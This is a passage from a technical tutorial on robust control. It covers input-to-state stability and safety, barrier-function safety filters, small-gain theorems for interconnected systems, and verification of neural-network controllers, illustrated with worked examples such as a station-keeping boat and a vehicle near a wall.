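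A larger λ gives a lower bound at first but makes it decay more slowly once the disturbance stops. Suppose that a current of 0.15 m/s has held the original boat off station and then stops. With λ = 0.75, the bound is 0.2 m at that moment and 0.016 m ten seconds later. With λ = 0.5, it starts at 0.3 m but falls to 0.002 m in the same time. A designer worried about rocks would prefer λ = 0.75, and one who needs the boat back in position quickly would prefer λ = 0.5. Both bounds are valid, so the designer can also use whichever is lower at each moment.

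### Comparing two disturbed motions

ISS measures the distance from a resting point, but an engineer may want to know how far a disturbance moves a system from the path it would otherwise have followed. Incremental ISS bounds the distance between any two trajectories:

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ β(|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|, t) + γ(max |w₁ − w₂|).

For a stable linear system, this follows from the ordinary bound, because the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation. A nonlinear system may be ISS without being incrementally ISS. Suppose that a thruster's push weakens between about 0.6 and 1.4 m from the buoy, so that

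dx/dt = −x³ + 3x² − 2.5x + w.

In still water the boat always returns to the buoy, and the cubic term makes the system ISS. But in a steady current of 0.5 m/s, a boat that starts at the buoy settles 0.29 m from it, while a boat with identical thrusters that starts 2 m away settles at 1.71 m. The two then stay 1.41 m apart.

The incremental gain can also be larger than the ordinary one. Opposite currents of 0.0005 m/s hold two of the cubic boats (dx/dt = −x³ + w) about 0.16 m apart. The currents differ by 0.001 m/s, and a current of that size would move a single boat only 0.1 m from its rest position.

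Sontag notes that two identical copies of a system without disturbances can be treated as one larger system. Incremental stability then means that the larger system approaches the set of states where both copies agree, so Lyapunov functions apply here too. A later section uses incremental ISS to compare a learned controller with the expert it imitates.

### ISS and the H-infinity norm

The H-infinity norm bounds the energy of a linear system's response, while the ISS gain bounds its peak. For the original boat, both are 1. A designer who has to keep the boat clear of a rock needs the peak bound, because a response with little total energy can still briefly become large. The H-infinity norm is the exact worst-case ratio, and it comes from the frequency response, which engineers can examine at each frequency. The ISS gain doesn't distinguish between frequencies, so it overstates the boat's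 motion tenfold in the first section's rapidly alternating current.

A nonlinear system may be ISS and have no finite energy gain at all. The cubic boat is an example, since its displacement can be any multiple of a sufficiently weak current that lasts long enough. Sontag proved that ISS is nevertheless equivalent to an energy-like bound in which increasing functions replace the squares:

∫ α(|x|) ds ≤ κ(|x(0)|) + ∫ γ(|w|) ds.

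Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, showed that nonlinear changes of coordinates for the state and the disturbance can give every ISS system an energy gain of at most 1, except perhaps those with four or five states. The exceptions arose from unsolved questions about which surfaces are equivalent to spheres. Jongeneel (2024), in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability*, explains that Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture has since settled the four-state case. *Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity* (2025) shows that if the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, some undisturbed systems with five states have no smooth version of the coordinate change.

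Grüne and colleagues see no practical consequences in their theorem, because finding the new coordinates is no easier than proving stability. The new coordinates also change the units in which disturbance and loss are measured. If v is the cube root of the current, the cubic boat settles within max |v|. This guarantee is proportional in v, with a gain of 1, but a current of 0.001 m/s still moves the boat by 0.1 m.

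## Keeping a disturbed system near its safe region

Input-to-state stability (ISS) bounds how far a disturbance can move a system from its resting point. Safety requires the system to stay within a given region, and neither property implies the other. A car that would settle at the right distance behind a lorry may overshoot and hit the lorry first. A robot that circles a warehouse all day never settles, but it is safe as long as it avoids the shelves.

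### Barrier functions

A barrier function h(x) is non-negative exactly in the safe region. It proves that an undisturbed system stays there if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Inside the region h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at the boundary it cannot fall at all. Outside the region h is negative, so the condition forces it to rise and the system heads back.

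Suppose a vehicle must not cross a line in front of a wall. Let x be its distance from the line in metres, positive on the safe side, and let the motor set its velocity directly, so that dx/dt = u. With h = x and a constant α, the condition is u ≥ −αx. For α = 2 per second, the vehicle may approach the line at up to 2 m/s from a metre away, but only up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away.

Engineers often enforce the condition with a safety filter. The filter takes a possibly unsafe command from another controller and replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. A control barrier function is an h for which such a command exists in every state.

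### The width of the intrusion

Now suppose that something pushes the vehicle with an unknown velocity d. The condition becomes

dx/dt ≥ −αx − |d|.

At x = −|d|/α the right side is zero, so a push that never exceeds |d| cannot carry the vehicle farther than that. The bound is proportional to the size of the push, with a gain of 1/α. For α = 2 per second and a push of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle crosses the line by at most 5 cm, and once the push stops, any remaining intrusion shrinks by at least half every 0.35 seconds.

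Raising α to 10 would reduce the intrusion to 1 cm. But the filter would then allow 10 m/s at one metre from the line, and the vehicle would have to brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, compared with 4 m/s² when α = 2. The bound also holds only if the vehicle can back away at 0.1 m/s. If it can't, a steady push of that size carries it further and further past the line.

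Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turn this into a general definition. A region is input-to-state safe if there is an increasing function γ, zero at zero, such that a system that starts in the larger region

h(x) + γ(max |d|) ≥ 0

never leaves it. For the vehicle, γ(r) = r/α. Romdlony and Jayawardhana had introduced the idea in 2016, using a set of states to avoid instead of a region to stay in. The name can mislead, because the guarantee covers the enlarged region and not the original one, as *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) points out. The enlargement is also in units of h, which need not be metres. If h = 4 − x², the safe region is |x| ≤ 2, and a γ of 0.41 allows |x| to reach 2.1.

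As with stability, safety without disturbances does not ensure that such a γ exists. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²(u + d), with safe region x ≤ 2.

With no disturbance, u = 0 is safe because x decays, but with d = 1, a system that starts at x = 2 reaches infinity in 0.69 seconds. One remedy is to add a term to the control equal to the rate at which h changes per unit of control, which here is −x². If s is the size of this term, it raises dh/dt by s², and the disturbance lowers dh/dt by at most s|d|. Since s² − s|d| is never less than −d²/4, the state stays below 2 + d²/4. For d = 1 this bound is 2.25, but the corrected system does not cross x = 2 until d exceeds 4.5.

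In this construction the guaranteed width grows with the square of the disturbance, so the guarantee is graded but not proportional.

### Accepting the intrusion or tightening the constraint

If crossing the line by 5 cm does little harm, the designer can accept the crossing, since the bound gives its size in advance. Otherwise, the designer can tighten the constraint by enforcing a smaller region whose enlargement still fits inside the original one. For the vehicle, this means moving the line back by 5 cm in the filter's calculations. The table shows where the vehicle stops if its other controller keeps driving it forward and the push is steady.

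| Push towards the wall | Original constraint | Constraint tightened by 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| none | at the line | 5 cm short |
| 0.05 m/s | 2.5 cm over | 2.5 cm short |
| 0.1 m/s | 5 cm over | at the line |
| 0.15 m/s | 7.5 cm over | 2.5 cm over |

With the tightened limit, the vehicle has 5 cm less floor to use even when nothing pushes it. But pushes of up to 0.1 m/s cause no violation, and stronger pushes cause only a small, bounded one.

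Some robust barrier conditions protect the original safe region from small disturbances, some keep the system within an enlarged region that grows with the disturbance, and some do both. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) compares the extra terms that designers add to the condition. A term proportional to s² keeps the system within an enlarged region, but in general it does not protect the original region even from small disturbances. A term γ₁s protects the original region from disturbances up to γ₁ but guarantees nothing for larger ones. Using γ₁s + γ₂s² gives both guarantees. With α(h) = h, the allowed value of −h is zero for disturbances up to γ₁ and then grows as (|d| − γ₁)²/(4γ₂).

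### What the extra caution costs

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, tested controllers on a simulated heavy truck. The vehicle ahead followed a recorded emergency stop, braking from 15 m/s at up to 8 m/s², while the truck could brake at no more than 6 m/s². The barrier function was the gap between the vehicles minus a required gap, which is about 21 metres by their formula when both travel at 15 m/s. They designed the controllers on a simple model and ran them on a detailed one, where the disturbance was the delay in the engine's and brakes' response.

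The ordinary controller let the gap fall below the required value, although the truck did not crash. A weak correction of Kolathaya and Ames's type also failed to keep the required gap. A stronger one kept it, but made the truck stay far behind even at constant speed, which would probably lead other drivers to cut in. Alan and colleagues therefore made the correction depend on h, so that it is strong near the boundary and fades deep inside the safe region. This tunable version met the requirement without leaving a large gap during steady driving.

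A strong correction may exceed what the actuators can deliver. In one example from *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026), the most cautious setting tried requires a correction of about 55 at the edge of the safe region, but the actuator is limited to 15. The paper derives the strongest correction the actuator can supply in each state. If the actuator cannot satisfy even the undisturbed barrier condition in some state, no tuning helps.

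All of these methods also need a region within which some available command can always keep the system. For most robots, designers can only approximate such a region numerically. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) warn that the safety guarantee disappears unless the computed region has this property exactly. A common workaround is to let the system leave the computed region but penalise this heavily, which guarantees nothing. Lunardi and colleagues instead use regions that the robot may leave for a limited number of time steps, provided that it can return without breaking the real constraints, such as avoiding obstacles. In simulations of a six-jointed arm, their controllers violated constraints less often than existing methods did.

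### When the filter sees the wrong state

A filter relies on an estimate of the system's state, which may be wrong because of errors in a camera or other sensor. If the vehicle's estimate of x may be off by up to e metres, an ordinary filter can let the vehicle cross the line by e. To prevent this, the filter must treat the line as e metres closer than it appears. As with the boat's sensor error, a larger α does not help.

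Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this to general systems. They evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and require it to hold with room to spare:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + e(a + b|u|).

The constants a and b bound how fast the terms of the condition can change from one state to a neighbouring one. The condition includes the term b|u| because a command may act differently in the true state than in the estimated one, and a larger command magnifies that difference. If the condition holds throughout, the system stays in the original safe region for every perception error up to e.

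If e is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues use this to work out how accurate perception must be in each state, and then how many training examples a learned perception system needs near that state. Their method requires a bound on the error in every state, and they note that machine-learning analyses usually focus on the average error.

### The Segway test

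Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe region limited its pitch angle and how fast that angle changed. They compared an ordinary filter with the measurement-robust one from the same starting point, in two scenarios:

- The reported pitch was always 0.2 below the true pitch, a worst-case error of the size that the robust filter assumed.
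- A learned model estimated position and pitch from a simulated camera running at 15 frames per second. Dean and colleagues trained it on 800 images with deliberately noisy labels, and the robust filter again assumed an error of at most 0.2.

In both scenarios the Segway left the safe region with the ordinary filter and stayed inside with the robust one. These are single runs, so they show that the ordinary filter can fail but not how often. In the camera scenario the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run. Dean and colleagues also estimated a and b from slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope between those points. They left tests on a physical Segway to future work.

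### Later filters

The measurement-robust guarantee holds only up to the assumed error. Nanayakkara and colleagues show a system that starts slightly outside its safe region and, under the measurement-robust filter, diverges once the error is large enough. Their own filter keeps the system within a bounded region. It doesn't need a value for e to run, though computing the exact guarantee requires one. The original region stays safe for errors up to one threshold, and an enlarged region stays safe for errors up to a second.

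Too much caution also causes problems. In a simulation of a robot weaving along a corridor, the most cautious setting kept the robot near the centre line and stopped it from following its route, although the actual error was small. Very cautious settings can even reduce the amount of error the system can tolerate, because they make the commands change sharply when the estimate changes slightly.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared several filters on a simulated quadrotor, with 1,000 flights per setting. At the larger of the two reported error levels, the ordinary filter allowed collisions in 17.7% of flights, and two fixed versions of Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter allowed them in 15.5% and 3.8%. A filter that looks for one command that is safe in every possible state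 had no collisions, but it failed to reach the goal in time in 2% of flights and took about 45 milliseconds per decision. Rober and colleagues' two new filters had no collisions and always reached the goal in time. The faster one, which uses a neural network to choose how much extra caution to apply, took 0.57 milliseconds per decision.

The neural-network version has no formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues also ran it on a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted and had an added error of 15 cm. It kept the robot clear of two obstacles in all ten trials, while the ordinary filter did so in seven of ten. If the two filters were equally safe, all three failures would occur with the ordinary filter by chance about one time in ten. A later section covers ways to estimate the necessary caution during operation.

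### Harms that do not come in degrees

Some violations do all their harm as soon as the system crosses the boundary. If the vehicle's line marks a live electrical cable, crossing it by 1 mm is about as harmful as crossing it by 5 cm. The slightest push can carry the original vehicle over the line, so no continuous function of the disturbance's size that is zero at zero can bound this harm. Kolathaya and Ames consider guarantees for disturbances of every size less interesting, because under a large disturbance such guarantees allow states far inside the unsafe zone.

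Many harms that look all-or-nothing have degrees if the designer measures the right quantity, such as the speed of impact in a collision. If the safe region ends at the wall, any push past that boundary is a collision, but the barrier condition also limits the vehicle's speed at the wall to 0.1 m/s. Tightening the constraint by 5 cm limits the impact speed to 0.05 m/s, even with a push of 0.15 m/s.

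For the cable, the designer has to rely on tightening. The system must then meet the strict requirement in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and never leave the safe region under any disturbance from a bounded set. Tightening can achieve this, but like the brittle boat theorem in the first section, it guarantees nothing once a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit. If the disturbance has no known maximum, finite tightening can make contact less likely but can't rule it out.

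Tightening can also use up the whole safe region. A doorway with 4 cm to spare on each side of the vehicle has no room for a 5 cm margin. The designer could raise α to 2.5 per second, which reduces the required margin to 4 cm, but the vehicle would then have to stay exactly in the centre of the doorway.

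## Combining the guarantees of connected parts, including software

A robot's safety filter takes its state estimate from a camera and its commands from another controller, and passes its output to motors that have their own controllers. Different teams often build and analyse these parts. If each part has a graded guarantee, an engineer can sometimes combine these guarantees into one for the whole machine, without analysing the machine from scratch.

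Stability of the separate parts is not enough for this. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives the example

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂x₁²

dx₂/dt = −x₂.

The second part always decays, and the first decays when x₂ is zero. But if both start at 2, x₁ reaches infinity after 0.35 seconds, before x₂ fades. The first part is stable when undisturbed, but it is not input-to-state stable (ISS) with x₂ as the disturbance.

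### Chains of ISS systems

In a chain, each part disturbs the next and nothing acts backwards. Suppose that w disturbs x, and x disturbs z. Sontag proves that the chain is ISS if both parts are, by choosing ISS-Lyapunov functions that match:

dV₁/dt ≤ θ(|x|) − α(|z|)

dV₂/dt ≤ κ(|w|) − 2θ(|x|).

Here θ(|x|) is the most that x can add to the energy of z, and V₂ is scaled so that it falls by twice that amount. Adding the two lines gives

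d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ κ(|w|) − θ(|x|) − α(|z|),

so V₁ + V₂ is an ISS-Lyapunov function for the chain.

For example, let dx/dt = −x + w and dz/dt = −z + x. If V₁ = z²/2 and V₂ = x²/2, adding the bounds on their derivatives cancels the x² terms and leaves nothing to limit x. Using V₁ + 2V₂ fixes this, because that sum falls whenever x² + z² exceeds 2w². This bounds the length of (x, z) by 2 max |w|, while the true worst case is 1.41 max |w|.

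Sontag uses the result to control a tumbling satellite that has jets for only two of its three axes. After a change of coordinates, two well-behaved parts feed a third, and a cubic term pulls that third part back towards rest. The chain is ISS, so bounded actuator errors cause only bounded motion.

The theorem does not guarantee that a chain of parts has a small gain. If ten parts in a row each have a gain of 1.5, a disturbance to the first can grow 58-fold by the end.

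### Closing the loop

If the parts also act backwards, the effect of a disturbance can return to where it started. Suppose that the first part has a gain of 0.5 from the second, the second has a gain of 1.5 from the first, and an outside disturbance w enters the first with a gain of 1. Once the effects of the starting point have faded, the largest values satisfy

|x₁| ≤ 0.5|x₂| + |w|

|x₂| ≤ 1.5|x₁|.

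Substituting the second line into the first gives |x₁| ≤ 0.75|x₁| + |w|, and therefore

|x₁| ≤ |w|/(1 − 0.75) = 4|w|.

The linear small-gain theorem is based on the same calculation. If the second gain rises by a fifth, to 1.8, the product becomes 0.9 and the amplification rises from 4 to 10. There is no bound when the product reaches 1.

In the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 1.5x₁, a steady w of 0.1 moves x₁ to 0.4, which equals the small-gain bound. With −0.5 in place of 0.5, the second part opposes the first and x₁ settles at 0.057. The bound is still 0.4, because a gain measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

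### Gains that are not constants

Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, extended this reasoning to ISS gains, which may be any increasing functions. Let γ₁ bound the effect of x₂ on x₁, and γ₂ the effect of x₁ on x₂. For a size s, calculate

a = γ₁(s) + ρ₁(γ₁(s)), then b = γ₂(a) + ρ₂(γ₂(a)),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are margins of class K∞. If some choice of margins keeps b at or below s for every s, the loop is ISS.

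The margins account for each part responding to the other part and to outside disturbances at the same time. With a cubic gain, two equal disturbances together can have eight times the effect of one, so adding their separate effects would underestimate the total. In the linear example, both margins can be 15%, since 1.15 × 1.15 × 0.75 is just below 1. The theorem also gives a formula for the gain of the whole loop. With the available room split equally between the two margins, it gives about 7.5 for the effect of w on x₁, although the true figure is 4.

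Sometimes the condition holds only for certain sizes. In the loop

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂², dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁,

the gains compose to s², which is smaller than s only below 1. If both parts start at 0.9 they return to rest, but if both start at 1.1 they grow without bound. Jiang and colleagues point out that a condition holding only for small sizes still proves local stability.

If 2 arctan x₂ replaces x₂², the condition fails for sizes below about 2.33 and holds above that. Large motions shrink, but almost any small displacement from rest grows until both parts settle about 2.33 away from rest. Jiang and colleagues call the corresponding guarantee practical stability, and its bound includes a constant that remains even without a disturbance.

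They also show that, for a certain class of systems, a designer can choose the controller so that one part has almost any desired gain function. This helps when the other part is fixed, for instance because another company makes it.

### A cube and a cube root

Grüne connects two of his earlier examples:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂³/2

dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + x₁.

The second equation is that of the cubic boat, with x₁ as the current. Its gain, (4r/3)^(1/3), is not proportional, so the linear theorem does not apply. But the first part has the gain 2r³/3, and the cube undoes the cube root:

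γ₁(γ₂(r)) = (2/3) × (4r/3) = 8r/9.

This is less than r for every positive r. The composition in the other order, about 0.96r, is also less than r, so the loop is stable at every size.

The factor 8/9 depends partly on the proof. Grüne lets the disturbance cancel a fraction λ = 3/4 of the decay in each part, which gives a loop factor of 1/(2λ²). With λ = 0.7, the factor would be 1.02, which is above 1, so the test would fail for the same stable system.

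Grüne's version of the theorem also limits the overshoot:

|x₁(t)| ≤ the larger of |x₁(0)| and 2|x₂(0)|³/3,

|x₂(t)| ≤ the larger of |x₂(0)| and (4|x₁(0)|/3)^(1/3).

If x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 2, the first bound is 5.3. In fact, x₁ cannot exceed 1, because x₁ + x₂/2 starts at 1 and never rises. The return slows near rest, as the theorem predicts. For example, x₂ takes about 2.75 hours to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

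### Networks

For a network with many loops, the cyclic small-gain theorem requires the gains around every loop to compose to a function smaller than the identity, such as 8r/9. In *Robust Control of Nonlinear Strict-feedback Systems with Measurement Errors*, Liu, Jiang and Hill use the theorem to design controllers that tolerate sensor errors, by turning the controlled system into a network of ISS parts.

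The cyclic test works when each part's bound depends on its largest incoming disturbance. It can wrongly indicate stability when the disturbances add up. Suppose each of three parts obeys dx/dt = −x plus 0.6 times the sum of the other two. The product of the gains around every loop is at most 0.36, which passes the test. But the three together are unstable, because when all are displaced equally, each receives an input 1.2 times its own displacement, which exceeds its decay.

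When effects add and gains are constant, the right test is whether the spectral radius of the matrix of all the gains is below 1. Here it is 1.2. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) generalises this condition to nonlinear gains. Roughly, whatever sizes the parts start with, one pass through all the gains must make at least one part smaller. *The Small-Gain Condition for Infinite Networks Modeled on ℓ^∞-Spaces* analyses this "no-joint-increase" condition for networks with infinitely many parts, which can serve as models of very large networks.

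A large network can fail the matrix test even when each link is weak, because the effects of the links add up. If every part acts on every other with a gain of 0.1, ten parts pass with a spectral radius of 0.9, but twelve fail with 1.1.

### A controller that updates only when it needs to

The simplest way to include a computer in this framework is to treat its imperfections as disturbances. Between updates, a digital controller acts on an old measurement. Mironchenko describes a method by Tabuada that treats the difference between the old measurement and the current state as a measurement error e. If the loop is ISS with respect to e, the computer can wait until e is large enough to cancel a chosen fraction of the decrease in the Lyapunov function before measuring again.

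For the boat with u = −x, holding the last measurement gives dx/dt = −x − e. If the computer updates whenever |e| reaches half of |x|, the boat still approaches the buoy at a rate of at least 0.5 per second, and the updates are a third of a second apart. Under mild conditions, Tabuada's theorem guarantees a minimum time between updates, so the computer never has to make infinitely many updates in a finite time.

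### Software needs a chosen distance

The error from a stale position measurement can be expressed in metres, but most errors in a program's state have no obvious size. Flipping the lowest bit of a 16-bit counter changes its value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 32,768. Flipping a bit that records whether an aircraft is on the ground may switch off entire functions. Some small-gain theorems, such as the one in Nešić and Teel's *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for hybrid ISS systems*, cover systems that jump as well as change smoothly, but whoever applies them must still decide which jumps count as small.

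Rungger and Tabuada leave that decision to the designer's two cost functions. Their property, input-output dynamical stability, has the same form as Grüne's dynamical version of ISS:

loss at time t ≤ the largest value of μ(γ(disturbance cost at time s), t − s) over all s up to t.

The function γ turns a disturbance into a loss, and μ gives how much of that loss remains after t − s steps. If the system has finitely many states, a computer can check the property in polynomial time.

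Their example is a robot that visits eight points, each one unit from the next, under commands sent by radio. At each step its position becomes 0.8 times the old position plus the command, which is zero if the packet is lost. A lost packet counts as a disturbance of size 1, and its effect is measured by the largest coordinate error. The controller they synthesise guarantees that a lost packet causes an error of at most 1.4 and has no effect after the next step. The worst case occurs when the robot is at (2, 0) and should move to (3, 0), but moves to (1.6, 0) instead.

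The full guarantee also covers sensor and actuator noise, with a gain of 10 if the noise's effect is allowed to fade by a tenth per step. Designing the controller on a finite grid of positions adds a further constant of 0.25. The guarantee is graded by the size of the noise, but it applies only if the radio never loses two packets in a row.

### Proportional changes in timing

In *Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems*, Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2015) call a system K-robust if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most K times that distance. They consider programs that receive a series of ticks and report whether the gaps between them exceed a limit.

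One program waits for the next tick before reporting the whole gap as "short" or "long". If every gap grows from exactly the limit to slightly more, its output changes from "short" to "long" for the entire run. A second program reports "short" as soon as a tick arrives and switches to "long" only when the limit passes. The same change alters its output only during the brief extra time in each gap.

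Their other example is a pair of circuits with a one-second delay. In one circuit the output feeds back into the delay, so a brief false pulse returns every second forever. In the other only the input enters the delay, so the pulse appears twice and then disappears. If distance means the total time that two signals differ, the second circuit is 2-robust and the first is not K-robust for any K.

No algorithm can decide K-robustness for all the programs that Henzinger and colleagues consider. For their circuits and a restricted class of programs, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

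### Counting violations

Specifications written in logic have no natural measure of distance either. For rules of the form "this must never happen", Bloem and colleagues describe a simple one that counts the time steps in which the environment breaks an assumption and those in which the system breaks a guarantee. A synthesis tool can then look for a controller that minimizes the ratio of system violations to environment violations.

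Suppose a controller must grant two kinds of request, but never both at once, and assumes the two never arrive together. When they do, it has to break a guarantee. A controller that ignores one request and then carries on breaks its guarantees in one step each time the assumption is violated. A controller that stops responding may break them in every later step, so there is no finite bound on the ratio of steps with broken guarantees to violations of the assumption.

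*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool with a weaker requirement: finitely many violated assumptions must cause only finitely many violated guarantees. The system therefore cannot keep violating its guarantees forever after the last violated assumption, but one violated assumption could still cause a million violated guarantees. Another approach, k-resilience, requires that no guarantees are violated after up to k violated assumptions, provided that the system has enough time to recover before the next group of violations.

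Counting does not work for promises that something will happen eventually, because no single step shows that such a promise has failed. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* instead uses a logic with more than two truth values and builds controllers that achieve at least a chosen value. Bloem and colleagues note that existing methods optimise only the worst case, so a controller may perform worse than it needs to when the environment is less hostile.

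### Changing the specification after a failure

A designer can also write a new specification that allows for what happened, instead of limiting the damage under the old one. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) automates this with a method that weakens the violated assumptions just enough to admit the observed behaviour. If no controller can then meet all the guarantees, the method weakens those too, using examples of how the environment could defeat the controller.

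One example is a controller that shares a data bus between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked. After a lock occurred, an earlier repair method deleted both that assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. A better repair assumes only that the bus always becomes unlocked again, and it keeps all the guarantees.

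The new method kept every original guarantee in all five case studies, while a baseline that could only delete rules lost some guarantees in three. But the search is slow. For a mine pump controller, it examined more than 4,500 specifications. Georgescu and colleagues suggest preparing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee.

The result is not a graded guarantee, because the method ranks repairs by logical strength and doesn't measure how much is lost. The new specification is also as brittle as the old one if its weaker assumption fails. Performance may suffer even when every guarantee still holds. For example, a bus that stays locked for an hour satisfies the new assumption, but a request made in that hour has to wait.

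*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) uses a logic whose requirements contain times and quantities. In its example, an underwater vehicle must regain sight of a pipeline within 5 seconds of losing it. In murky water, the system might relax this limit to 15 seconds, then restore it when the water clears. The software looks for the smallest relaxation that works, so the loss is measured in seconds. However, there is no advance guarantee of how many seconds a given level of murkiness will add.

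### What a component's contract must record

To combine parts without reanalyzing each one, an engineer needs a contract for each part. The contract must state the part's gain from every input, the range over which that gain holds, the units of the input and output, any constant term, and the rate at which effects fade.

A loop's guarantee can hold over a narrower range than the guarantees of its parts suggest. In the loop with gains of 0.5 and 1.5, |x₁| can reach 4|w| and |x₂| can reach 6|w|. If the first part's gain holds only while |x₂| is below 0.9, the contract for the pair, starting from rest, is a gain of 4 from w to x₁ only for |w| below 0.15.

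A mistake in units can make a fragile loop look safe. Suppose the first team measures x₂ in centimetres and reports a gain of 0.005 metres per centimetre, while the second reports 1.5 metres per metre. Multiplying the bare numbers gives 0.0075, but the true product is 0.75. Both gains must also use the same measure of a signal's size. If one part limits only the energy of its output and the next part's guarantee requires a limit on the peak, their gains do not combine.

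For software, the designer's cost functions determine the units in which disturbances are measured. The robot's contract allows an error of 1.4 per lost packet and assumes that two packets in a row are never lost. A radio supplier might instead promise that no outage lasts longer than 50 milliseconds. If the robot receives a packet every 20 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond outage can destroy two or three in a row, which the robot's contract does not cover.

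## Verifying a neural-network controller against disturbances

A component's contract has to specify a gain and the range over which it holds, but a neural network comes with neither. Training adjusts the network's weights until it performs well on a set of examples, but this does not limit its behavior between those examples. Engineers can get a bound in three ways. They can treat the network as a partly unknown component and apply the tests for model error. They can find a Lyapunov function and have a computer check it over a whole region. Or they can choose a network structure that guarantees a bound whatever weights training produces.

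Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (2025) that deciding whether a loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. Practical methods therefore use tests that may fail to certify a stable loop.

### A boat steered by two neurons

Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that training has given the boat from the first section this controller:

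u = −1.2 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x).

The thruster pushes the boat back at 1.2 times its distance from the buoy on one side and 0.8 times on the other. A steady current c towards the weaker side holds the boat at a distance of 1.25c, so the true gain is 1.25.

The robust-control tests can prove this gain. The controller differs from the rule u = −x by at most 20%, like a thruster with an unknown error of up to δ = 0.2, so the bound for that case applies here. It was |w|/(1 − δ), which is 1.25|w|.

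Verifying a larger network requires computing how far it departs from a linear rule. The useful measure is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the network and a linear controller that already works. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For this controller, the difference has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2. The network itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, and multiplying the largest amplifications of its layers gives a quick upper bound of 2.04. Neither of these last two numbers proves stability, because the rule u = +x has a Lipschitz constant of only 1 and drives the boat away.

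### Treating the activations as uncertainty

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, apply this idea to whole networks. They put the network's weights into the known part of the loop and its activations into the uncertainty block, next to the plant's own uncertainty. The analysis then uses only one fact about each activation: its output y lies between zero and its input v. Engineers call this a sector bound, and for ReLU and many other activations it takes the form

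y(v − y) ≥ 0.

A quadratic constraint requires a quadratic expression in a component's input and output signals to be non-negative at every instant. An integral quadratic constraint requires this only after integration over time, and it can also describe many kinds of plant uncertainty. A computer then searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that does not increase under any signals satisfying the constraints. This search is a convex problem, expressed as a linear matrix inequality. Repeating it with increasing uncertainty gives the largest disk margin that the method can certify.

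Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the controller to increase its reward. The second tests the updated controller and, if it fails, replaces it with a nearby one that has a certified margin. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler demonstrate this method in a simulation of a flexible rod on a cart. They chose disk margins partly because aviation regulators already state requirements as gain and phase margins.

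Sector bounds discard information, and the two-neuron boat shows how much this can matter. They allow both neurons to output zero at once, although exactly one of them is active whenever the boat is off station. With both at zero the boat has no control, so the test cannot prove that it returns. But the controller

u = −0.8x − 0.4 ReLU(x)

gives the same command for every x, and the same sector bound now proves a gain of 1.25. Whether a controller passes can thus depend on how its designer writes it.

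Detailleur and colleagues point out that robust control uses inexact descriptions for components that nobody knows exactly, whereas the activations are known. The polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0 describe ReLU exactly, and they rule out the case in which both neurons are zero. Smooth activations such as tanh have no exact description of this kind, so Detailleur and colleagues propose similarly shaped substitutes that have one.

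### How alpha-beta-CROWN checks a region

The second approach trains a Lyapunov function V, often itself a network, together with the controller. Training penalises sampled states where V does not decrease. A separate program must then prove that V decreases everywhere in the region. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a logic solver that searches a bounded region for a violation and can prove that there is none.

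Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain a faster kind of program, which computes guaranteed bounds on graphics processors. Suppose that the two-neuron controller updates ten times a second, so that

x(next) = x + 0.1(u + w),

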